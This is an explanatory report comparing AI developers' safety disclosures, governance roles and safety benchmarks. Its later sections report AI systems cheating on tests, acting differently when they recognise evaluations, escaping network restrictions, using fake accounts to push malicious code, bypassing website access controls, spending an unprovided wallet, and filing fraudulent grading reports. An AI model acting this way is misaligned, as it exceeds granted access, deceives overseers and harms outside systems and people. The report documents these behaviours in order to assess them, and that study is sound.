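| Watermarks or labels | 7 of the 8 companies that make images or audio | 6 of 9, including three credited because of Chinese law |
| Red-teaming | 10 of 16; 2 covered every listed risk | No separate indicator |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5 of 16 reported safety evaluations | 5 of 9 |
| Bug bounties | 8 of 16 | 5 of 9; 3 clearly cover unsafe behaviour |
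| Outside testing before release | 8 of 16 had external red-teaming | 4 of 9 |
| Protection of model weights | 5 of 16, not counting Palantir's automatic marks | Not scored |
| Human uplift trials on the flagship model | Not scored | 0 of 9 |
| Independent review of the developer's own tests | Not scored | 0 of 9 |

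## Who inside a developer can check or stop a decision?

Because outsiders can confirm little about a developer's tests, much depends on whether anyone inside the company can question or stop a release. Other high-risk industries divide this work among several people so that those who gain from going ahead aren't the only ones judging whether it is safe. Stelling and colleagues looked for the same roles in twelve developers' safety frameworks.

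Suppose a developer wants to release a model that might help criminals break into computer networks. The risk owner, perhaps the head of the product, is responsible for keeping that risk within limits. A risk officer makes sure the company assesses the risk properly but doesn't own it, so has less reason to play it down. An advisory committee examines the evidence and can argue against the release. Internal auditors, who work independently of the product team, check whether staff ran the tests and installed the protections they described. A committee of the board oversees the executives and can overrule them.

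Most of the frameworks lack most of these roles. The medians and zero counts in the table are this report's own calculations from the published marks.

| Role | Highest mark | Median | Companies at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner of each risk | 75% (Microsoft) | 10% | 4 |
| Risk committee of senior managers | 90% (G42) | 0% | 9 |
| Executive risk officer | 75% (Anthropic) | 0% | 8 |
| Committee that advises management | 90% (OpenAI) | 5% | 6 |
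| People who can challenge management | 50% (G42, NVIDIA, OpenAI) | 10% | 5 |
| Central risk team | 50% (NVIDIA) | 0% | 9 |
| Internal audit | 50% (Microsoft) | 0% | 7 |
| Board committee on risk | 90% (Naver, OpenAI) | 0% | 7 |

Some of the better marks are for roles with unclear duties. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the safety framework but also approves training and release decisions, so the officer may be checking decisions they helped make. Microsoft's general internal audit covers its framework, but the company does not make clear whether auditors examine AI risks or only check that staff followed procedure. G42 promises internal audits of compliance with its framework, which a company could pass even if its framework's rules were weak.

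Companies describe how they make decisions more fully than who could object. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model.

### Do good practices exist but go unadopted?

Of SaferAI's four dimensions, risk governance has the widest gap between the peer ceiling (75 per cent) and the median (20 per cent). Stelling and colleagues suggest that this may be because companies have not adopted existing practices. Other industries have long used risk officers, auditors and board committees, which AI companies could copy. Risk analysis, where the peer ceiling is only 39 per cent, may have no such models to copy.

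The marks partly support this reading. Anthropic scored 49 per cent for risk governance, so a company could write down far more than the median company did. But the ceiling is 26 points higher, and reaching it would take a set of provisions that no company has combined. Some of the roles may be alternatives. Anthropic relies on an officer, OpenAI on an advisory group and G42 on a committee of managers. Because SaferAI scores each role separately, a company that chooses one loses marks for the others, even if its choice works well.

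G42 also raises the ceiling, because it alone has the highest marks for a managers' risk committee and for external audit. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. Without G42, the ceiling would be 70 per cent and the median 18 per cent, by this reference's calculation, so the gap would still be wide.

Companies may reach higher scores on governance than on risk analysis partly because governance is easier to describe. Naver scored 90 per cent for board oversight by giving the final decision to its board or the risk management committee. To score well on risk analysis, a company has to produce probabilities and thresholds that it may not know how to calculate. But no company scored above 50 per cent for internal audit or a central risk team, so AI developers would have to look to other industries for a good model of either.

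The evidence that companies haven't adopted these practices is weaker, because SaferAI reads only frameworks. Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA scored zero on internal audit, but large listed companies like these very probably have internal auditors. Outsiders don't know whether those auditors examine the dangers of AI models.

Meta scored zero for encouraging staff to speak up, based on its July 2025 framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta promises confidential or anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation in its April 2026 framework. Reports go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Meta needed no scientific advance to add these commitments, which supports the idea that many companies could improve their own if they chose to.

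### Who decides whether to release a model?

The Future of Life Institute compared five developers' arrangements in late 2025. The table combines its evidence with SaferAI's.

| Developer and framework date | Who advises | Who decides | Who reviews the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Staff and outside experts, in some cases | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
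| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | A board committee, which can reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Not named | An "appropriate governance function" | Not named |
| Meta, July 2025 | A review group from several disciplines, as needed | A leadership team with unnamed members | Not named |
| xAI, August 2025 | Not named | Not named | Not named |

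OpenAI's staff compile a model's test results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from across the company. The group judges how dangerous the model's abilities are and whether the planned safeguards are enough. It concluded that the reasoning version of GPT-5 had reached the High threshold and needed safeguards before release. A second report then described those safeguards.

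But the group can only advise OpenAI's leadership, which can reject the advice or decide without involving the group. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing this power, which would in effect give the group a veto. A veto would be a stronger check, although the group's members would still be employees who might fear for their jobs if they used it.

The board's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power, since it can demand information and reverse a decision. It can stop a dangerous release only if it hears about the decision beforehand. If it learned afterwards that leadership had overridden the advisory group, it could withdraw the model but not undo any harm.

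At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a release, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, before the release goes ahead. In its April 2026 framework, Anthropic also promises to show unredacted risk reports to a large number of employees. This gives more people the information they would need to object, but it does not let them stop a release.

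An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that could review the company's response when a model neared a danger threshold. The September 2025 version replaced their names with the general phrase in the table. The councils may still do this work, but in 2026 the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body could halt a release independently of the company's executives.

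xAI promises to assign owners to risks but doesn't identify who makes the final decision. This matters because xAI says the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a test reveals. Somebody has to make that judgement, and outsiders can't tell who it is. A Safety Index reviewer called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" for lack of a clear decision-maker or any advisory, audit or oversight body.

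A company's legal structure can also limit what its executives do. One Safety Index indicator covers whether a company has enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit. SaferAI rates companies on the narrower question of whether any body outside the board oversees decisions. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for its Trust, Google DeepMind 10 per cent and the other ten companies zero.

The Future of Life Institute gives each company a single grade for governance. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-, while the other four companies got an F. The grade covers four indicators, one on legal structure and three on whistleblowing, so readers can't tell how much a company's legal structure affected its grade.

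### Can employees raise the alarm?

Whistleblowing matters most when the official checks fail, such as when an executive ignores the risk officer. Only two of the Index's nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, publish a whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind and Meta have disclosed some of their whistleblowing arrangements, partly through the Institute's survey.

Reviewers credited these policies with letting employees report through several channels, some anonymous, and raise concerns specific to AI, such as a breach of the safety framework or a misleading statement to a regulator. The policies are much weaker on what happens after a report. Even the best companies scored at or near zero on standards for investigating reports and for checking that the system works.

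Employees also need a way to report a concern without going through the person it is about. Under its 2025 framework, Anthropic lets employees report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and promises a route to the board if the complaint concerns that officer. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

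Reviewers judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud had acted inconsistently with their own policies. They cited Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement, retaliation complaints at Google DeepMind and an alleged firing at OpenAI. Some of these are only allegations. At Alibaba Cloud, they cited retaliation against someone who had reported a sexual assault. That case is relevant to whether staff feel safe speaking up, but it doesn't show how the company would treat a warning about a dangerous model.

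SaferAI's marks show that a promise to protect whistleblowers does not guarantee a trusted channel for raising concerns. xAI scored 75 per cent for speaking up because its framework promises to protect whistleblowers, including those who warn government agencies of an imminent threat. OpenAI publishes a full policy for raising concerns, which xAI does not, but it scored only 25 per cent because its framework mentions the policy without promising protection from retaliation.

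### When does a warning leave the company?

Executives may also need to warn a government about a dangerous test result or an accident. The Future of Life Institute found no written requirement for OpenAI to notify any outside body if tests show that a model exceeds the company's threshold for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind plans to tell governments if a model crosses a danger threshold and poses a material risk to public safety that the company hasn't reduced. In 2025, Z.ai had a written policy of promptly telling a regulator about unacceptable risks, but it had not published a safety framework.

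NVIDIA scored highest for escalation procedures, at 75 per cent, because it promises regular safety drills to test its emergency plans. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere scored zero.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts a UN scientific panel's findings about an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, AI agents under test bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Without that information, an executive with full authority to stop the tests could not have used that authority properly.

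### A governance map and a register of decisions

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose two documents that a developer could publish without waiting for competitors or a new law. The first, a governance map, would show who can stop a very large training run, the release of a highly capable model, or the use of AI agents outside a test environment. It would also show who can override that person and which body must hear about the override.

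The second is a register of important decisions, which staff would fill in before acting. Each entry would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether the company could still stop or undo it. Staff would later add what happened. The public would see a summary with the decision-maker's name and whether anyone had objected. An independent supervisor would see the evidence and the objectors' names, so that junior staff could object without being named publicly.

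Rosenbacke and colleagues also set a standard for judging what companies publish. Under that standard, a company should give a named person, a date, a number that others can check, and an example of a stop that it has used or tested under independent observation. If it has neither used nor tested one, it should say so. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea.

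A map of who holds formal authority over decisions would add the most information at companies whose frameworks are vague. Google DeepMind would have to identify who can halt a release, and xAI would have to identify who weighs benefits against risks. OpenAI has already disclosed that its leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, so its map would mainly add names and the rules for reporting an override. The map would not show whether people at any of these companies use their authority.

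If OpenAI published in the register how often its advisory group objected and how often leadership overrode it, outsiders could see whether the group ever changed a decision. But a company with no objections might have made only sound decisions, or its staff might have been afraid to speak. Frequent stops could mean that supervisors were alert, or that earlier checks had failed. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge more informative than the number of stops.

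The main weakness is that the independent supervisor doesn't exist yet. Until it does, a company would choose which decisions to record, and nobody outside could check for omissions. A register might list every public release but leave out an earlier choice to skip a test or classify an incident as minor. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the register to include such choices, but each company would interpret that rule for itself, so two companies could report different numbers of objections only because they counted different decisions.

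Publishing could also harm a company more than the proposal suggests. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect some administrative burden and reputational harm, but think a company could limit its competitive disadvantage because it would disclose nothing about its models' abilities. A record that an executive had overridden a warning could become evidence in a lawsuit after an accident. Companies would then have a reason to describe objections vaguely or settle them before anyone wrote them down. Details of who holds which power could also show outsiders whom to pressure.

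In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. These evaluators could check a register against what they saw inside the company. They would still lack two features of bank supervision that Rosenbacke and colleagues consider essential: pay that doesn't depend on the company they supervise, and the power to order it to stop.

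## Can developers' own safety test results be compared?

Developers' safety test results are rarely comparable, because companies choose different tests and run them under different conditions. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by the Stanford University institute HAI, lists which of 18 benchmarks seven developers reported for their flagship models. Nine measure capability in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and nine measure "responsible AI", which includes safety, security, fairness and truthfulness. By this reference's count, the developers reported 36 of the 63 possible results on capability and 5 of the 63 on responsible AI.

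| Flagship model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI reported one responsible AI result, for StrongREJECT, a security benchmark that no other developer reported. The other four results came from Anthropic and Mistral. At most one of the nine benchmarks therefore has results from two developers, and none has more.

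A developer with a zero in the table may still have run safety tests. xAI, for example, published dangerous-capability results for Grok 4.1. Stanford HAI notes that developers run their own evaluations and red-teaming, but rarely disclose results on tests that other companies also use.

At least one of the benchmarks has since become too easy for the best of the newer models. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly all the hacking tasks in Cybench, and that Anthropic described the benchmark as saturated in the model's system card. A developer that needs a harder test may write its own, which leaves outsiders with even fewer results they can compare across developers.

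Some qualities are also hard to measure with a single test. Stanford HAI gives the example of fairness, which depends on context, so a measure that works for a hiring tool may not work for a system that diagnoses patients. An employer might want similar selection rates across groups, but a disease may be more common in one group than another. Refusing dangerous requests and resisting jailbreaks are easier to test the same way everywhere, so this difficulty explains fewer of the gaps in those areas.

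### What must match before two results can be compared?

Two developers can report the same benchmark and still have measured different things. The table lists the main conditions that have to match.

| Condition | How a mismatch can mislead |
|---|---|
| Test items | Easier or more familiar questions raise the score |
| Model version | An early version may behave differently from the released one |
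| Protections on or off | Filters and refusals can hide what a model is able to do |
| Effort to draw out the ability | Better prompts, more tools or more computing time raise the score |
| Number of attempts | More tries give a model or an attacker more chances to succeed |
| Pass mark | A looser definition of success raises the score |

Even a test's answer format can change how models compare, as Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) show in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* In its system card for o3, OpenAI reported results on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, and o3 tied with an earlier model, o1, at 59 per cent. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to identify every correct answer.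 o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent, so the easier version may have hidden real progress. SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder version after the system card came out, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it.

Whether to test a model with its protections on or off depends on the question. A test with them off shows what someone could do with stolen weights or a successful jailbreak, while a test with them on shows what an ordinary user is likely to get. Comparing the two kinds of result can mislead readers. Stanford HAI warns against doing so for AILuminate, a benchmark of responses to dangerous requests, because testers ran some models with external filters and others without.

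The number of attempts can make equally well-protected models look very different. Suppose a jailbreak works 3 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of ten attempts works is:

1 − (1 − 0.03)¹⁰ = 26 per cent

One developer could report 3 per cent and another 26 per cent for models that resist the attack equally well.

What counts as a pass matters because a model can reach the right answer by cheating. Kouremetis gave 22 models a set of 23 hacking tasks and checked how they solved them. Some models searched the internet for published solutions or read the answers from the test system's files. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. For the same model, a developer that excluded such passes would report a lower score than one that counted them.

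### The same refusal rate on different tests

In a hypothetical example, developers A and B each test their own model with 1,000 dangerous requests, and both report a 95 per cent refusal rate. Some requests are blunt, such as a direct question about how to make a poison. Others are disguised, perhaps as research for a novel. Developer A uses mostly blunt requests, while B uses equal numbers of each.

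| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt requests refused | 900 of 900 | 500 of 500 |
| Disguised requests refused | 50 of 100 | 450 of 500 |
| Reported refusal rate | 95% | 95% |
| Expected rate on B's test | 75% | 95% |

A's model answers half of the disguised requests and B's answers a tenth, so A's model is five times as likely to help someone who disguises a request. Readers could see this if both developers reported results for the two kinds of request separately. They would also need to know how often each model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would score 100 per cent.

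### Can outsiders repeat the tests?

If outsiders could repeat a developer's test, they could run it on other companies' models and compare the results. But Wan and colleagues found that companies often publish too little detail for outsiders to repeat their tests. In Stanford HAI's breakdown of the 2025 Transparency Index, companies satisfied an average of 32 per cent of the indicators on risks and 40 per cent of those on capabilities. IBM satisfied all the indicators on risks, Anthropic and OpenAI 60 per cent, Google and Meta 20 per cent, and Alibaba, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI none.

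Outsiders may be unable to reproduce a result even when the developer describes the method in detail. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that some results depend on private tests, private versions of a model or private software that helps the model do the task.

Overlap between training and test data also makes results hard to compare, and no company in the Transparency Index disclosed it adequately. If a model saw 40 of a test's 100 questions during training, answered all 40 correctly and got half of the other 60 right, it would score 70. An equally able model that had seen none of the questions would score 50.

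When test questions also appear in a model's training data, a test of dangerous knowledge makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A test of refusals makes it look safer, because the model may have learned to refuse those particular requests without learning to refuse similar ones. Publishing the questions makes a test easier to repeat, but also makes them more likely to end up in training data.

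### A standard for reporting tests

McCaslin and colleagues propose STREAM, a standard for what developers should disclose about their tests. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities and has 28 criteria. At most 23 apply to any one test, because some are alternatives, such as those for tests graded by people and those for tests graded by a model.

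The criteria cover most of the conditions that must match for results to be comparable. Under them, a developer should identify the exact model version, describe which protections were active and explain how it tried to draw out the model's ability. It should also report the number of test runs, the uncertainty in the results and, where relevant, how well people did on the same test. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer should give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the system card.

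Reed and colleagues, who had all helped to write STREAM, applied it to three system cards from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed available: those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across the three cards, developers at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria and fully met eight. Their reporting of individual tests was much worse. For their best-documented tests, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind 5 of 19.

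All three developers used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test but reported the results differently. Google DeepMind gave the margin of error but left out human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Readers therefore couldn't make the same comparison for all three models, even though most of the missing details would have been easy to supply.

Human scores can change how readers interpret a model's results. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. The virology comparison was uneven, however, because the experts had taken a harder version of the test than the model had.

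None of the three developers met the other seven criteria. For example, none gave a sample question, stated what evidence would have changed its conclusion, or fully described how it had drawn out the model's ability. Without that description, readers can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak attempt to test it. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have withheld some details for security or commercial reasons.

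The study is small and more than a year old, and it reports an impression that system cards were becoming more detailed. STREAM also improves only the reporting, so two developers could meet every criterion and still have used different tests, though readers would at least know not to compare the results.

### One outsider testing every model

If one outside evaluator runs the same test on every model, most of the test conditions can match. The Future of Life Institute does this for part of its domain on current harms, using Stanford's HELM Safety and HELM AIR benchmarks, TrustLLM, and tests from the Center for AI Safety. HELM Safety combines five sets of questions on subjects such as social bias, self-harm and harassment. One set also tests whether a model is too cautious to be helpful.

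Shared tests can also become too easy. Most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1 on HELM Safety, and Stanford HAI suggests the benchmark may no longer meaningfully distinguish them. The Future of Life Institute still found clear differences between companies across all its benchmarks. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, while Mistral and DeepSeek did much worse than the other companies. The Institute treats these results as a floor because the benchmarks miss many real harms, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's self-harm.

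The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker has a wider range of tests, with 17 benchmarks, some of which use jailbreaks that members of the public devised in competitions. Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks, run new models on them and keep the questions private so that they stay out of training data. The table shows results for three models released in November 2026. Lower figures are better.

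| Model | Chemical weapons: chance that one jailbreak attempt works | Biological weapons: chance that one jailbreak attempt works | Share of runs in which the model cheated | Results available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% | 16 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% | 8 |

These figures are much easier to compare than those in developers' system cards. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model in the cheating test faces the same 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, a model that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using.

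Results for one model don't necessarily reflect its developer's other models. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs, but its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent. The number of available results also differs between models, so an average for GPT-6.2 Astra would cover more tests than one for Gemini 4 Neon. Because the questions are private, readers have to trust Gray Swan's judgement that they are fair and relevant.

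Outside tests also can't fully replace developers' own, because outsiders need special access to measure what a model could do without its safeguards.

Two outside evaluators may also measure different things under the same name. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating if it goes beyond the permitted scope of a task or breaks an explicit rule. It detects cheating with an automated monitor that may miss some cases, so it treats its figures as lower bounds. Gray Swan also counts runs in which a model reaches a goal in a way that undermines the goal's purpose. If each evaluator tested a different model and reported the same cheating rate, that wouldn't mean the two models behaved equally well.

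### Models that recognise a test

Identical tests can still mislead if one model is better at recognising them and behaves differently when it does. A small experiment shows how much this could matter. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, placed two Anthropic models in an environment designed to tempt them into cheating. In some runs, the instructions began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

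| | Cheating rate without the sentence | Cheating rate with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Difference | 23 points | 46 points |

The sentence doubled the gap between the models, although the task stayed the same. The findings cover only one environment, and peralice calls them tentative because they came from a couple of days' work. But they suggest that a comparison could depend on how obvious the test is.

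Developers have begun to report how often their models recognise tests. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that 43 per cent of its audit transcripts showed signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers can't adjust the test results for this effect.

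Outside testers face the same difficulty. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of the institute's evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models knowing they were being tested.

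## What does it mean when a developer discloses nothing?

When a developer discloses nothing about a control, outsiders usually can't tell whether it has one. For example, Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft a zero for detecting insider threats because they found no description of a programme for this in relation to its AI models. Microsoft would have received the same score whether it had no such programme, ran one secretly, or had described one in a document that the researchers didn't find.

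The Future of Life Institute says it also has trouble distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice in its own index, because companies control what they disclose.

### Adoption and disclosure

Suppose a benchmark asks about 100 controls and gives one mark for each control that a developer has documented. If the assessors never give credit for a control that the developer lacks, its expected score is:

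S = a × d

Here a is the share of the controls that the developer has adopted, and d is the share of those adopted controls that it discloses clearly enough for the assessors to find and accept them. The table applies the formula to two imaginary developers.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Controls adopted (a) | 80% | 50% |
| Adopted controls disclosed (d) | 40% | 90% |
| Expected score (S) | 32% | 45% |
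| Controls adopted but not disclosed | 48 | 5 |

A has 30 more controls than B but scores 13 points lower. A has adopted 1.6 times as many controls, but B discloses 2.25 times as large a share of its controls. Outsiders can't correct for this because they can't calculate d, the share disclosed, without knowing about the undisclosed controls.

Silence is stronger evidence of absence for some controls than for others. Suppose a reader starts by thinking that a company is as likely as not to have a certain control, so a is 0.5. If a search then finds nothing, the probability that the company has the control is:

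a(1 − d) ÷ (1 − ad)

The probability that a company that discloses nothing has the control falls to 9 per cent if companies with the control disclose it 90 per cent of the time, but only to 44 per cent if they disclose it 20 per cent of the time.

A public bug bounty is like the 90 per cent case. Wang and colleagues point out that companies have an incentive to publicise a bounty, since outsiders won't report flaws to a programme they have never heard of. An insider-threat programme is more like the 20 per cent case, because staff who know how it works may be able to evade it.

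### How uncertain is a score?

Readers who don't want to guess d can calculate bounds on adoption instead. Counting every undisclosed control as absent gives the lower bound, and counting every one as present gives the upper. Developer A's adoption is then between 32 and 100 per cent, and B's is between 45 and 100. The true figures, 80 and 50, fall within these ranges, but the ranges overlap, so a reader couldn't tell which developer had more controls.

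The table applies the same method to the White House commitment on protecting model weights. The bounds are this report's own calculation and do not account for the three marks that Palantir received automatically.

| Companies | Measures documented, of 3 | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | 2 each | 67% | 100% |
| Amazon, Google | 1 each | 33% | 100% |
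| Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 0 each | 0% | 100% |
| All 16 companies | 8 of 48 in total | 17% | 100% |

A company may have a control even if no evidence of it was found, so every company's true score could be as high as 100 per cent. If the companies' documents are accurate, the average of 17 per cent is therefore a minimum, not an estimate of what they did. The marks don't even prove that Anthropic protected its weights better than Adobe did.

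Only evidence that a control is absent can lower an upper bound. Such evidence sometimes exists for other controls. For example, Wang and colleagues found that Apple's bug bounty doesn't cover its AI systems.

For model weights, the researchers' published reasons help a little in explaining what a missing disclosure means. Companies other than Palantir missed 37 marks. By this reference's count, Wang and colleagues describe a related document or statement that fell short in 14 of these cases and report finding nothing relevant in the other 23. Three of the 14 involve IBM, which sells security services of this kind to clients but did not clearly disclose using them when training its own models. Meta had said it intended to detect insider threats but had not shown that it had begun.

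If all 14 near misses reflected real controls, the total would rise from 8 to 22 of the 48, or 46 per cent. Nobody knows whether they do, and the result depends heavily on how strictly the researchers read a few sentences.

### Why might a company keep a safeguard secret?

Security is the most obvious reason for a developer to disclose nothing. A thief could use a detailed account of the defences around a model's weights to plan a way past them. But a company can usually confirm that it has a control without explaining how it works. If IBM uses its own security products, for example, saying so would hardly help an attacker.

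Security concerns also can't explain why a company discloses nothing about harmless activities. No company got the mark for helping citizens understand AI, work that would be pointless to do in secret. Either the companies did little of this or the researchers set a high standard. OpenAI, for example, helped launch a $2 million fund for AI education but got no mark because the fund's description covered AI's capabilities and not its limitations or impact.

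A company may also disclose nothing because it legally needs permission to reveal what it has told a government or another company. Meta, Microsoft, Palantir and Scale AI all provide services to the US government, but Wang and colleagues couldn't tell what information about their models they shared along with those services. Confidentiality may explain some of these gaps. But OpenAI and Anthropic earned the mark for sharing information with the government without having to publish what the US AI Safety Institute learned from their models.

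Companies may also fear liability. In one wrongful-death lawsuit, a family alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time, and a detailed public record of such changes could help plaintiffs in similar cases. A precise promise is also easier to enforce than a vague one. California can fine a large developer for violating its own safety framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

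However, the Future of Life Institute reports that five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and the EU approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-makers, which are among the details that would make a violation easiest to prove. Companies may have omitted these details to limit their liability, but they may also have left out thresholds because they didn't know how to set them.

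A company may have commercial reasons to publish selectively. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta all reported that they had tested their models by attacking them, but Wang and colleagues found no published results from these tests. A company that reports its tests without the results could gain a reputation for testing without revealing that its model did badly. But these companies may have withheld the results because publishing them would help attackers, so the missing results don't prove a commercial motive.

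### Should silence count as zero?

The argument for scoring silence as zero is that the developer knows the answer and can often provide it with little effort. Anthropic, for example, has a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each. Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same. They also consider it fair to judge companies on public evidence because the companies made their commitments publicly and have endorsed transparency.

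Under other scoring rules, companies could score higher by disclosing less. If assessors left out every question that a company hadn't answered, it could document its two best controls, say nothing about the other 28 and score 100 per cent. If they assumed that undisclosed controls existed, a company with no controls would get full marks for publishing nothing.

Scoring nondisclosure as zero can also make it more informative over time. Companies with good controls have the most to gain from publishing them, and as they do, the companies that remain silent are increasingly those with few good controls to report. This works only if disclosure is easy and safe, so this scoring suits bug bounties better than the protection of model weights.

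The main objection is that the rule can punish good practice. Developer A would lose 48 marks for controls that it uses but does not disclose. It could raise its score without becoming safer by moving staff from running those controls to writing about them. A small company may have fewer people to spare for writing disclosures, and a careful one may refuse to publish details that could help a thief. Customers or regulators might then favour a developer with weaker protections because of the zero.

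The rule is a reasonable way to measure how fully a developer accounts for its practices in public, but the resulting score is a poor estimate of what the developer does. A benchmark could warn readers of this and keep the incentive to disclose by publishing the bounds beside the score. It could also use separate labels for "nothing found", "evidence fell short" and "evidence of absence". Wang and colleagues published their reasons for each mark, so readers can already draw many of these distinctions themselves.

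### Credit for promises a company doesn't keep

Assessors can also make the opposite error and give credit for a control that a company doesn't use. The formula then needs another term:

S = ad + (1 − a)c

Here c is the share of missing controls that the developer gets credit for anyway. Suppose Developer B publishes convincing promises for 30 per cent of the 50 controls it lacks. The 15 undeserved marks raise its score from 45 to 60 per cent, above its true adoption of 50 per cent. Counting every undisclosed control as absent would then no longer guarantee a lower bound on adoption.

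xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card, which Stelling and colleagues report, is a real example of a broken promise. An assessor who read only xAI's framework could give it credit for promising to share evaluation results. One who looked for a model card at the time of the release would have found nothing.

xAI had not published a card for Grok 4 when it released the model. The missing card doesn't prove that xAI ran no tests, because it could have tested the model privately. A later card could fill the gap in the record, but it wouldn't help anyone who had to decide at launch whether to use the model.

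Requiring evidence of action reduces this error. Wang and colleagues gave Apple no mark for its plan to label AI-generated images because Apple hadn't shown that it was doing so. But some of the evidence they accepted was indirect. Six companies got a mark for sharing safety information with other companies because they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, which exists partly for that purpose. Membership makes sharing likely, but it doesn't show that a particular member shared anything. Anthropic got its mark for an insider-threat programme because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that it had one, though a company's own statement isn't proof either.

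### When openness counts against a developer

A developer that discloses its failures gives critics evidence to use against it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* described how the company would track, investigate and disclose cases in which its models acted against its wishes. OpenAI published six reports alongside the framework. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases by 16 October.

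Some of the cases were serious. In one, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning beforehand included questions about whether this was ethical. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and used the money to complete a task. In October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports on its findings.

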